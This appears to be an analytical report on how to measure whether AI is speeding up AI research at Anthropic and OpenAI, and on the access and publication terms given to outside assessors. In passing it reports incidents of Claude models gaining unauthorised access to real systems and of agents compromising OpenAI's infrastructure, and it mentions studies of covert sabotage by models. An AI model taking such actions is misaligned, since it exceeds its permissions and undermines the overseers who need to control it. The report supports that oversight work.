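Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under alternative analyses. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR said this result might be lower because the original calculation understated Anthropic's early scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than other developers do. METR judged overall that progress was about twice as fast, but that 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't be surprising.

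METR also warned that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. The recent trend is about 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies an earlier trend of about 15. If the normal rate had been 18, the ratio would be 1.6. The index also covers tasks that are easy to verify, so it may overstate improvement on other work.

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a different pattern also fits well: a one-off jump at Mythos Preview, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. This pattern would suggest a smaller lasting effect, because a jump from one large training run can't recur every few months. The data don't settle which pattern is right.

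METR guessed that about 80 percent of the current acceleration came from AI. Anthropic's threshold applies to the observed pace divided by the pace without AI. Taking the old pace as 1, the observed pace is 1.9, an increase of 0.9. If AI caused 80 percent of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, and AI's effect would be 1.9/1.18, or about 1.6. The same calculation for the ends of METR's confidence interval gives a range of 1.4 to 2.1. But if progress without AI would have slowed to 0.9 because new ideas were harder to find, AI's effect would be 1.9/0.9, or about 2.1. Anthropic could therefore be below or above its threshold on the same benchmark scores.

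Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks the threshold "has already been crossed", based on her reading of the assessment and the policy. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company would publish its own analysis of where it stands against the policy. Anthropic should specify in that analysis how long a doubling must last to count as sustained, since METR's faster period covers only about a year.

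The 80 percent figure is the weakest part of the argument, and outsiders can't check it because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR reviewed internal compute records and is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that one such cause may have been large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic may have started using about a year after OpenAI did. That would explain a doubling at each company without help from coding agents, which were too weak in 2024 to explain the first doubling.

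Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites work by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, which suggests that much of the speed-up came from faster growth in inputs such as spending and staff. They don't establish how much of it came from AI. Their result could be compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because a company can hire more staff and run more experiments without training its final models on much more compute.

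### Separating better methods from more chips

Effective compute, the measure that combines chips and better methods, can grow faster even when methods improve at a constant rate. For example, a developer's effective compute might grow sixfold in one year and tenfold in the next, while its physical training compute grows threefold and then fivefold. Better methods would then account for a twofold gain in each year.

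| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in effective compute | 6x | 10x |
| Growth in physical training compute | 3x | 5x |
| Growth in efficiency | 2x | 2x |

Effective compute grew sixfold in the first year and tenfold in the second, while physical compute grew threefold and then fivefold. Efficiency is effective compute divided by physical compute, so it doubled in both years. If capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute, the models improved about 1.29 times as fast in the second year (ln 10 / ln 6), but the methods improved at the same rate as in the first. If physical compute had instead grown threefold in both years, efficiency would have risen 3.3-fold in the second year, and the methods would have improved about 1.7 times as fast as in the first (ln 3.33 / ln 2).

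Even then, the assessor couldn't credit AI with the difference, because the developer might have doubled its research staff or bought more chips for experiments. The assessor could also miss a real contribution from AI if efficiency doubled in both years but people alone would have improved it only 1.5-fold in the second.

The figure for physical compute can also include gains from research. Suppose training calculations grew fivefold but chip-hours only fourfold, because agents had written software that used each chip more efficiently. The extra factor of 1.25 comes from research, but it would appear in the table as hardware growth. An assessor should therefore record both calculations and chip-hours.

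### The time series an assessor should request

The assessor needs the scores and the inputs for the same models over the same period:

- **Frozen tests.** The developer should run every model on the same test files with the same scoring rules, and report loss per byte. Tests eventually become too easy, so it should add harder ones while the old ones still work and run both for a while. Otherwise the new test creates its own break. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that abilities relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure even in public models.
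- **Training dates and release dates.** If a developer finishes two models a year apart but releases them four months apart, a chart by release date makes progress look three times as fast. The assessor also needs the date when staff first used each model, since that is when it could begin to help with research.
- **Unreleased and failed models.** METR's estimate rose when it included Anthropic's newest internal models. The developer should provide unreleased models from the earlier years as well, because adding only recent ones could steepen the end of the line. Failed runs show how much compute it spent between successes.
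- **Training and experiment compute.** Separate totals for pre-training, later training and experiments would show whether a better score followed a larger run or a larger research programme. Most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ calculations in training, according to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, but that upper limit doesn't show how quickly the amounts were growing.
- **Staff and agent use.** Monthly figures would let the assessor see whether progress sped up before or after agents became common. dprkay expects a fairly long delay between the arrival of a model and its effects on later ones, so an acceleration in the same month as a new tool probably has another cause.
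- **At least two years before adoption.** AI wrote very little of Anthropic's code until early 2025, so its series should begin no later than early 2023. OpenAI's median researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026, which means that its series should begin by January 2024. A shorter baseline could mistake one slow year for the normal pace.

The assessor should use the adoption records to choose the break date before looking at the scores. With Mythos Preview, moving the break by one model more than doubled the apparent acceleration. If several dates are reasonable, the assessor should publish the result for each.

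## Baselines for a whole research programme

Trends in model scores can show when a developer's progress sped up, and task-level trials can show how much sooner people finish set tasks with AI. To estimate AI's effect on the developer as a whole, an assessor has to compare entire teams or entire periods with different access to AI.

Task trials fall short because they assume that giving one person AI leaves everyone else's results unchanged. Suppose an agent helps a researcher find a setting that stops training runs from crashing. She posts it in a shared channel, and by the next day her colleagues are using the setting too, even on tasks where the trial forbids AI. Those tasks go faster, so the trial understates the benefit of AI.

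Shared chips cause the opposite error, making a trial overstate how much AI speeds up research. If researchers with agents submit three times as many jobs to a cluster, other people's jobs wait longer. Part of the difference in speed between the two groups then comes from who got the chips first.

A trial that switches AI on and off for single tasks also can't measure the effects of reorganising work around AI, because it leaves the organisation as it is. Over a year, a developer might merge teams that used to hand work to each other, rewrite its documentation for agents, or let agents start experiments overnight.

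### The same projects with the old and the new model

In a predecessor comparison, two groups do the same research work, one with the new model and the other with its predecessor. The difference between their results measures the new model's marginal research impact. Nobody has to work without AI, so participants being out of practice at doing so is less of a problem than in a trial that bans it.

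The assessor freezes the project queue (the developer's list of planned work) and makes two copies of the codebase. Two groups with similar experience then work down the same list for perhaps eight weeks with the same budget, and one group, chosen at random, gets the new model. If both models run behind the same interface, it will be harder for staff to guess which one they have. At the end, the assessor tests each group's improvements on the same reference training run.

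METR has done something similar on a small scale, without human teams. The Decoder reports that six AI models worked separately on the NanoGPT speedrun, each starting from the March 2026 record with a budget of up to $10,000. METR also estimated that people had needed about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, for each 1 percent speed-up. That estimate is very uncertain, but it includes the time people spent on failed ideas, which made up most of the total.

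Both groups need the same starting point because the easiest improvements go first. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples and takes the low-hanging ones. Suppose a codebase has eight easy improvements left and twelve hard ones. The old model finds the eight easy ones in a month, and the new model takes over and finds five hard ones the next month. The new model would look worse, though from the original starting point it might have found all eight easy improvements and three hard ones in a month.

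The queue of projects can favour one of the models, as the choice of tasks can in a trial. The assessor should therefore report results separately for projects proposed before and after staff tried the new model.

The two groups' budgets have to be equal in total cost. If the new model costs three times as much to run, equal agent-hours would give the group using it far more money. The groups also can't share discoveries until the end, and the developer pays twice for one list of projects. Few developers would do this with a large part of their research.

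### Staggered access for teams

Staggered access disrupts research less because each team keeps doing its own work. The developer gives the new model to some teams immediately and to the others later, in an order the assessor draws at random. The waiting teams keep using the old model and provide the baseline.

Suppose the teams that get the new model early go from an average of 12 validated improvements a quarter to 18, while the waiting teams go from 10 to 13. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases:

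effect = (18 − 12) − (13 − 10) = 3

This assumes that without the new model, the early teams would also have gained 3 and reached 15. Their 18 improvements are then 20 percent more than they would otherwise have made. But the waiting teams' output grew by 30 percent. If the early teams' output had grown at the same rate without the model, they would have reached 15.6, and the effect would be only 2.4. The assessor should choose between the two calculations before seeing the data. Randomly assigning many teams would also make the two groups' starting levels similar, so the choice would matter less.

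The estimate also assumes that the early teams don't affect the waiting ones. Suppose 2 of the waiting teams' 13 improvements came from ideas that the early teams found with the new model and shared. Without those ideas, the waiting teams would have made 11, and the effect on the early teams would be 5.

Diverted compute has the opposite effect. Suppose the early teams ran so many extra experiments that they took chips from the waiting teams, and as a result each early team made one more improvement and each waiting team made one fewer. With the original division of chips, the averages would have been 17 and 14, and the estimated effect would have been only 1.

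| Hypothetical result | Early teams | Waiting teams | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new model | 12 | 10 | |
| After, as observed | 18 | 13 | 3 |
| After, without shared discoveries | 18 | 11 | 5 |
| After, without diverted compute | 17 | 14 | 1 |

Chip diversion and shared discoveries could both affect the same quarter, and an estimate of 3 might then be about right only because the errors cancelled out. Fixed chip budgets for every team would prevent most of the diversion. Dated records can show where each shared discovery began, and the assessor can give access to whole clusters of teams that use the same code, so that most sharing stays inside a cluster.

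The assessor could also vary the share of teams with early access, for example 20 percent in one cluster and 80 percent in another. If waiting teams do better in clusters where more teams have the new model, discoveries are probably spreading between teams. If they do worse, the teams with early access may be taking chips from them. This comparison requires many clusters, because two clusters might differ for other reasons.

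Chance also makes such small numbers hard to interpret. If improvements arrive like independent random events, comparing one early team with one waiting team gives a margin of error of about 14 improvements. With 20 teams in each group, the margin falls to about 3.2, still slightly more than the estimated effect of 3. Observing the teams for several quarters would help, but the developer would have to keep the new model from the waiting teams for longer.

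### Periods when a model is withdrawn

A developer sometimes has to withdraw a model for reasons unrelated to measurement, such as a security incident. The assessor can then compare research before, during and after the withdrawal. This requires nothing extra from the developer, but the comparison is valid only if nothing else important changed at the same time, and a serious incident usually changes many other things too.

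The comparison also has to continue after the model returns. Suppose teams make 20 improvements in a normal month, 14 in the month without the model and 26 in the month after. Over the three months they made 60, as many as in three normal months, so the withdrawal delayed research without reducing it. An assessor who stopped after the second month would have reported a loss of 30 percent. Stopping early can also miss a loss, because teams might spend a short withdrawal finishing projects that the model had helped them start, and the loss would appear only months later.

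### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack provides some data on such a period. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold, while smaller training runs, evaluations and other research continued.

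On 7 August, OpenAI found early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, and restricted work on Astra to higher-security environments. OpenAI reports that the allocation of GPUs (the chips that train and run models) to Astra-class work fell a further 59.2 percent during the following week. The allocation to other model classes rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

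These percentages imply that, for every 1,000 GPUs in the workloads OpenAI analysed, roughly 255 were on Astra-class work before the restriction and 745 were on other models. A week later the numbers were about 104 and 873, so the total had fallen by only about 2 percent.

This is good evidence that researchers can quickly find other uses for chips, and OpenAI also cites anecdotal reports of them doing so. An assessor should expect compute to move between teams in a staggered rollout too, unless the developer fixes each team's budget. A rule that restricts work on one model may likewise barely change a developer's total compute use.

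The data don't show what happened to research output, because they count a GPU the same whether or not its experiment is useful. Researchers had chosen to use those chips for Astra, so the replacement work was probably less valuable to them, at least at first. If each redirected GPU produced half as much useful research as the others, output would have fallen by about 9 percent while GPU use fell by 2 percent.

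The week before the restriction was also an unusual baseline. Between 20 July and 6 August, most of the GPUs on Astra-class reinforcement learning were being used to test safety and security improvements, so part of the later fall could reflect the end of those tests. New safeguards also used compute. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it covers. If the GPU totals include monitoring, a constant total would include less compute for research than before.

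OpenAI's figures cover reinforcement learning on Astra, so they don't show whether staff also lost Astra as a research assistant, or how much research slowed if they did. If Willison is right that the summer's jump in agent spending came from staff gaining access to Astra, the model became more available as a research tool in the same weeks that OpenAI restricted its training. An assessor who compared July's research output with August's would be measuring the combined effect of both changes.

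The restrictions had downsides that GPU totals don't measure. According to Fortune (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson said the restrictions had delayed Astra's release by some weeks. Part of that delay came from extra safety work before launch, so it doesn't measure lost research either.

An assessor with internal access could learn more from the same weeks. OpenAI would need to list the experiments planned on 6 August and the model each one required. The assessor could then follow the Astra projects and similar projects on other models until the end of the year, and compare how many in each group produced an improvement that OpenAI used. OpenAI didn't choose the restricted projects at random, but the assessor could use results from before July to check whether the two groups had been progressing at similar rates.

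### Anthropic's pauses

Anthropic's pauses offer less data on compute and more on staff. On 30 July, the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, and discussed them again a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). After the incidents, it paused some training environments while it added monitoring and strengthened their isolation. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that about 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy teams. Researchers also switched from pre-training to safeguards and security.

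These reports include no GPU allocations to compare with OpenAI's. Even if they did, any fall in Anthropic's research output would reflect the loss of staff as well as the paused training.

The restart may be more useful. An OODA Loop summary of the same title says that Anthropic paused higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks and has since resumed most of them, while some wait for manual review or better monitoring. An assessor could treat this as staggered access and compare research that resumed early with research that resumed late. But Anthropic held back the riskiest environments longest, and those may also have been the most productive.

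On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would delay pre-training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company is moving more than 100 additional employees, including some senior technical leaders, to safety projects. Smaller-scale research continues, so this is another partial pause in which the labour supply also changed.

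Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that, in the same announcement, Anthropic said it will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on the capabilities of that model's successors. This is a more promising opportunity for measurement because capabilities researchers would continue without a model that already exists. But if the wait applies to every team at once, there is no comparison group, and two weeks is too short for most projects. Staff might also postpone work until they can use the new model.

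Anthropic could remove some of these problems with a small change: when the 14 days end, it could give the model to a random half of the capabilities teams and make the other half wait another six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that a law could begin with a wait of 60 to 90 days. If legislators adopted such a wait for safety reasons, developers would already bear most of the burden of the experiment.

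### The cost of withholding a model

Developers might reasonably object that withholding a better model slows their research while competitors move ahead. A small random holdback would limit that slowdown. If a new model raises output by 20 percent and a tenth of teams wait eight weeks for it, the company produces about 1.7 percent less over those weeks than if everyone had the model, which is less than one working day of progress. The developer could exempt security teams and anyone handling an emergency, provided that it names them before the draw.

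A small holdback is also less precise. In the earlier example, with 36 teams using the new model and four waiting, the margin of error would be about 5 improvements, too wide to detect an effect of 3. If the developer repeated the holdback with six successive models, using different waiting teams each time, the margin on the average effect would narrow to about 2. Each model's individual effect would remain uncertain, but the developer would have a usable estimate of how much a typical new model helps.

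Some staff will resent waiting for access, and a few will ask a colleague to run something for them. A developer can avoid much of the selection that spoiled METR's follow-up trial by assigning access itself, enforcing the order through account permissions and checking usage logs for exceptions. As in a task trial, the analysis should count every team in its assigned group, even if some members used the tools early.

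Developers retire old models to free chips for newer ones, which makes later comparisons harder. A developer could preserve a snapshot of each model and restore it only for comparisons. The snapshot should include the model's weights and the agent's software, tools and standard instructions, since these also affect performance. It should also include a set of recorded tasks to confirm that the restored agent performs as it used to. The restored agent would have to run under current security rules, which may slow it down, so the new model should face the same rules during the comparison.

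People's habits are harder to restore. A researcher who has learned to hand an agent a full day's work will get poor results from an older model that needs correcting every hour. Comparisons should therefore take place soon after a release, while staff still know how to use the older model. Staggered access helps here because the waiting teams keep working as they did before.

For longer periods, an assessor could multiply the gains between successive models. Gains of 20, 15 and 10 percent give a combined gain of about 52 percent (1.2 × 1.15 × 1.1). If each estimate has a margin of error of about 10 percent, the combined figure has one of about 17 percent. The combined figure can also miss the value of reorganising the company around agents, which may take longer than any single comparison lasts.

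### Whether the feedback can sustain itself

An estimate of how much each new model adds to research would also help determine whether AI progress could keep accelerating even if outside inputs such as staff and chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration. It doesn't require AI to do all the research, and it is a weaker condition than an "intelligence explosion", which they define as capabilities reaching infinity in finite time.

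In their model, better algorithms produce a more capable AI system, which adds to research effort, which in turn finds better algorithms. New ideas also become harder to find, which weakens the loop. Acceleration sustains itself if:

r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. The second term, e, measures how strongly research effort responds to a more capable model, and c measures how strongly capability responds to more efficient algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

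They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so r is 1. They set c to 6.5, which means that doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. The product then exceeds 1 if e is greater than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research 15 percent more productive.

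Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that each additional point in a model's score raises engineers' output by 9 percent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies hadn't established that AI sped up engineers at all. If Anthropic's staff were right that their output had grown fourfold, each point added about 9 percent, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. At 15 percent a point, output would have grown more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that acceleration is probably not self-sustaining yet, but that the feedback is growing stronger.

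The 9 percent figure could be too high. Cunningham and colleagues think staff very likely overestimated their gain, and point out that labour is only part of research. If labour and compute have equal weight, quadrupling labour only doubles research effort, which lowers the figure to about 4 percent per point.

The figure is an average, so it could also hide a recent rise. If the first 10 points raised output 1.5-fold and the last six supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the figure for those six would be about 18 percent a point, above the threshold.

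The threshold is just as uncertain. The threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency comes from a study of pre-training, and other estimates are higher. If the gain is sixfold and research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 9 percent, the same as the estimate. With a tenfold gain it falls to about 7 percent, and the same survey answer would imply that acceleration is already self-sustaining. But if agents have made research effort grow fivefold a year while efficiency only triples, the threshold rises to about 23 percent. In a note that accompanied an earlier version of the paper, two of its co-authors, Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), call the calibration "very loose" and say its most uncertain part is the effect of better models on algorithmic progress.

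A developer could replace every one of these assumptions with internal data.

| Quantity | Cunningham and colleagues' value | Internal data that could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | 3x | Small models retrained with each year's methods |
| Yearly growth in research effort | 3x | Spending on staff, experiments and agents, adjusted for price changes |
| Extra research effort per ECI point | about 9%, from a staff survey | Staggered access, repeated for each model |
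| ECI points for doubling effective compute | about 4.5 | Models of several sizes, trained with the same method |

To calculate the growth in research effort, the assessor weights the growth of each input by its share of spending. Suppose staff account for 30 percent of spending and double in a year, experiment compute accounts for 60 percent and triples, and agent inference accounts for 10 percent and grows twentyfold. Research effort then grows about 3.2-fold (2^0.3 × 3^0.6 × 20^0.1). If the assessor left out the growth in agent inference, the estimate of research effort at the end of the year would be about a quarter too low.

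The staggered-access result needs two conversions. If the new model produces 20 percent more validated improvements and scores two ECI points higher, the gain is about 9.5 percent per point. If the true gap is only one point, the gain is 20 percent per point. The assessor should therefore combine results from several models instead of relying on one pair.

The other conversion is from improvements to research effort. If teams with 20 percent more of every input make only 12 percent more improvements, then a model that raises improvements by 12 percent is equivalent to 20 percent more effort. Cunningham and colleagues suggest measuring this relationship by giving teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Because this would be expensive, they also suggest two cheaper alternatives. A developer could vary the amount of AI labour instead of moving people between teams, or ask managers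 how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

An assessor could also estimate e from the accounts alone. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, e equals the share of research spending that goes to agent inference, multiplied by how much one ECI point is worth compared with running more agents. They derive 0.15 to 0.3 for the second factor from older studies. If agents take 20 percent of spending, each point adds about 3 to 6 percent to research effort. Even with the higher value, e would pass the 15 percent threshold only if agents took at least half of all research spending. This method takes little work, but it assumes the developer already divides its budget in the most productive way, which is doubtful when agent use grows so quickly from month to month.

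Even if the condition holds this year, it might not next year. Suppose training costs come equally from two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Total cost can't fall by more than half, however efficient that process becomes, and the acceleration will fade unless AI starts to improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. An assessor should therefore repeat the calculation for each new model and record which parts of training its improvements affect.

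## Access and publication terms in existing agreements

Internal data could replace most of the assumptions behind an estimate of research acceleration, but an assessor can use those data only on terms the developer accepts. Those terms also determine how much of the result the public can read. METR, Apollo Research and a few other organisations have worked under such agreements, none of which gives an assessor everything an acceleration audit needs.

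### Reviews of a developer's own report

Outside groups began by testing AI models rather than the companies that develop them. OpenAI has let these groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, they examined abilities such as working alone on long tasks, deceiving people and hacking. Tests before a release have lasted from less than a week to more than 20 working days. These tests require access to a model but not to records of how staff use it, so they can't show whether research at the company has sped up.

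Anthropic gave METR broader access in 2025 for a pilot review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model secretly works against the people who run it. METR received some unredacted internal documents and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

The spring 2026 review, in which METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey, had similar terms. METR received a non-public supplement to the company's report and could ask questions in a joint Slack channel. Anthropic summarised its follow-up conversations with survey respondents instead of sharing the raw exchanges, so METR couldn't check whether a question had influenced someone's answer.

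Anthropic also had a general veto over publication. It didn't use the veto, even though METR wrote that the company's evidence was inadequate to establish its conclusion. An unused veto can still influence a review, because an assessor may soften a criticism before the developer sees the draft, without readers knowing. The number of significant objections in METR's review suggests that this wasn't much of a problem here.

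METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states that METR did not consider whether Anthropic was right to leave non-public evidence out of its report. METR had received some of that evidence through other work with the company. An assessor without that history might have had less evidence to work with.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, covers all the developers that agreed to take part. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). Each also shared non-public information about what its models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how the pace of progress was changing. METR first wrote a private report for each participant. It wrote the public report after the participants had approved which non-public information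 it could disclose.

METR designed this exercise to examine companies periodically, without waiting for a model's release. That would suit an acceleration audit, which needs a series of comparable measurements and has to include models that a company uses only internally. The approval rule is less suitable because a fact stays secret if the company doesn't respond to a request to disclose it. An agreement could instead let the assessor publish anything that the company hasn't redacted by a set date.

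### METR's acceleration assessment at Anthropic

METR's autumn assessment mainly examined research acceleration, and found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. The work ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR employees, according to Bot Mutiny. METR held about 15 interviews.

thezvi reproduces METR's summary of the data it could use, which included:

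- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of algorithmic efficiency in pre-training and reinforcement learning
- training compute in many areas
- headcount, and the staff to whom Anthropic credits particular advances
- spending on agent inference over time
- lines of code and pull requests for the company and some research teams
- staff surveys of AI uplift, by team
- documents about research that agents had done autonomously

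This covers much of what an acceleration audit needs. The summary doesn't mention event-level logs of agent sessions and experiments. METR may still have seen some, since Anthropic redacted the detailed description of the data.

Two Anthropic researchers met METR's team frequently, collected data and did some of the analysis. METR believes the two know more about measuring acceleration than anyone else at the company. Their help probably saved METR a lot of time, but it also meant Anthropic's own staff prepared part of the evidence.

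The interviews had a wide scope set in advance, which excluded particularly sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic also withheld relevant information it considered too sensitive. These gaps could matter because METR's view of what might slow further progress changed several times as it received more detail.

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether a finding depended on redacted information. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

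The terms did not stop METR from criticising the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same terms, agreed that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". METR also said the redactions limited how it could communicate its more detailed estimates. Under terms like these, an assessor can publicly disagree with a developer but can't give readers enough evidence to decide who is right.

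### Anthropic's embedded assessors

On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished that work, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had become embedded assessors. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open, according to another Reuters story, published by CNA as *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. METR had published its proposals the day before the announcement, including private interviews with staff and timely publication.

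The six assessors have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company encourages employees to share information with them as they would with a colleague. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic worries that details of its architecture could leak, since the assessors may also work for other companies, but it will generally try to share these details after an internal review if the stakes justify it.

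Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

- Tier one assessors carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms.
- Tier two assessors receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. Assessors may challenge the redactions in public.
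- Tier three assessors have employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in tier two. METR's team is in this tier.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. These terms are clearly better than those of the acceleration assessment, which let Anthropic remove anything that wasn't already public.

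The improvement might be smaller for an acceleration audit. Clubic reports that Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, and an estimate of acceleration depends on those details. Even narrow categories could therefore cover most of the evidence.

The rule on architecture could also make an audit of acceleration difficult. A safety assessor can often test a model without knowing how it works inside, but an assessor of acceleration may need to know whether a gain came from a new design and whether an agent proposed it. As a compromise, Anthropic could label the old and new designs A and B and let the assessor choose the model sizes and supervise the test runs. The assessor could then measure the gain without learning the design, but would still need Anthropic's help to find out whether an agent proposed it.

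Anthropic hasn't listed research acceleration among the embedded team's subjects. ETV Bharat quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that the acceleration assessment began well before the embedded programme and is separate from it. The team might still be able to study acceleration as part of its work on risk, because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for the pace of research. METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. If that rule applies to the people who measured acceleration, they can't check their conclusions against what the embedded team has seen.

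### Payment and commercial ties

A month earlier, Anthropic had announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. The work includes alignment assessments, safeguard tests and red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture's specialists would have access "comparable to an employee's", but that the details were still being worked out. By mid-October, Anthropic said all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights.

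Anthropic is paying for Accenture's work directly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the effort over five years. Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

Accenture and Anthropic also have a large business relationship. In December 2025, they announced a joint business group, training on Claude for about 30,000 Accenture staff, and access to Claude Code for tens of thousands of Accenture developers. They also planned a product to help companies measure the value of AI-assisted software development and expand its use. That product would create an especially awkward conflict of interest in an acceleration audit of Anthropic, because Accenture would be judging how productive Claude makes Anthropic's programmers while trying to persuade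 other companies that Claude will make theirs more productive.

On the day Anthropic announced the partnership, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking for embedded assessors to be "meaningfully independent". They wrote that, at a minimum, frontier AI companies should not own or govern an assessor or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

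Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business. Anthropic's direct payments don't break the letter's rules unless they depend on what Accenture finds. The payments could still influence Accenture, which may want Anthropic to renew the contract. A fund that several developers pay into would weaken that incentive if someone other than the developers chose the assessors. Anthropic and OpenAI currently choose their own assessors.

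METR relies on donations. It states on its website that it accepts no compensation for risk assessments, but that developers have given it access and tokens for its work. In the acceleration assessment, it used free tokens from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data. If Claude did that analysis, METR should check a sample by hand, for the same reason that Anthropic should have people check Claude's ratings of its own work.

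Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives. That doesn't fully answer the criticism, because an investor in an AI company need not be an AI company or an executive of one. METR could publish its major donors' stakes in AI companies and keep staff with close personal ties to a developer off that developer's audit.

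### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September, after Anthropic had pledged to admit embedded assessors, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, gives many of the terms. (Mowshowitz also writes as thezvi.)

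- Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models could covertly work against the company's intentions and whether its safeguards would detect this.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. It can sample versions of the model from during training, along with records of its behaviour. OpenAI and METR have also agreed in principle on a test of the company's monitoring systems.
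- Transluce will look for gaps in the alignment tests that OpenAI runs after post-training.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

These are all studies of alignment, safeguards or monitoring. Goodfire's work in particular resembles a service to OpenAI more than an audit, as Mowshowitz points out. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

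Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. It may not ask for a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and list the questions it couldn't assess.

Statements by employees fall under a stricter rule. Apollo can't publish information from staff conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

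The rule is partly justified, because an employee may be mistaken or have incomplete information, but it would work badly in an acceleration audit. Suppose an assessor interviews 12 researchers, and nine think agents have sped up their team while three think agents have slowed it down. If OpenAI confirmed only the nine favourable accounts, readers would learn that three were missing, but not that those three described a slowdown. The assessor could try to confirm them from experiment logs, but some facts, such as who first suggested an idea in a meeting, may exist only in people's memories.

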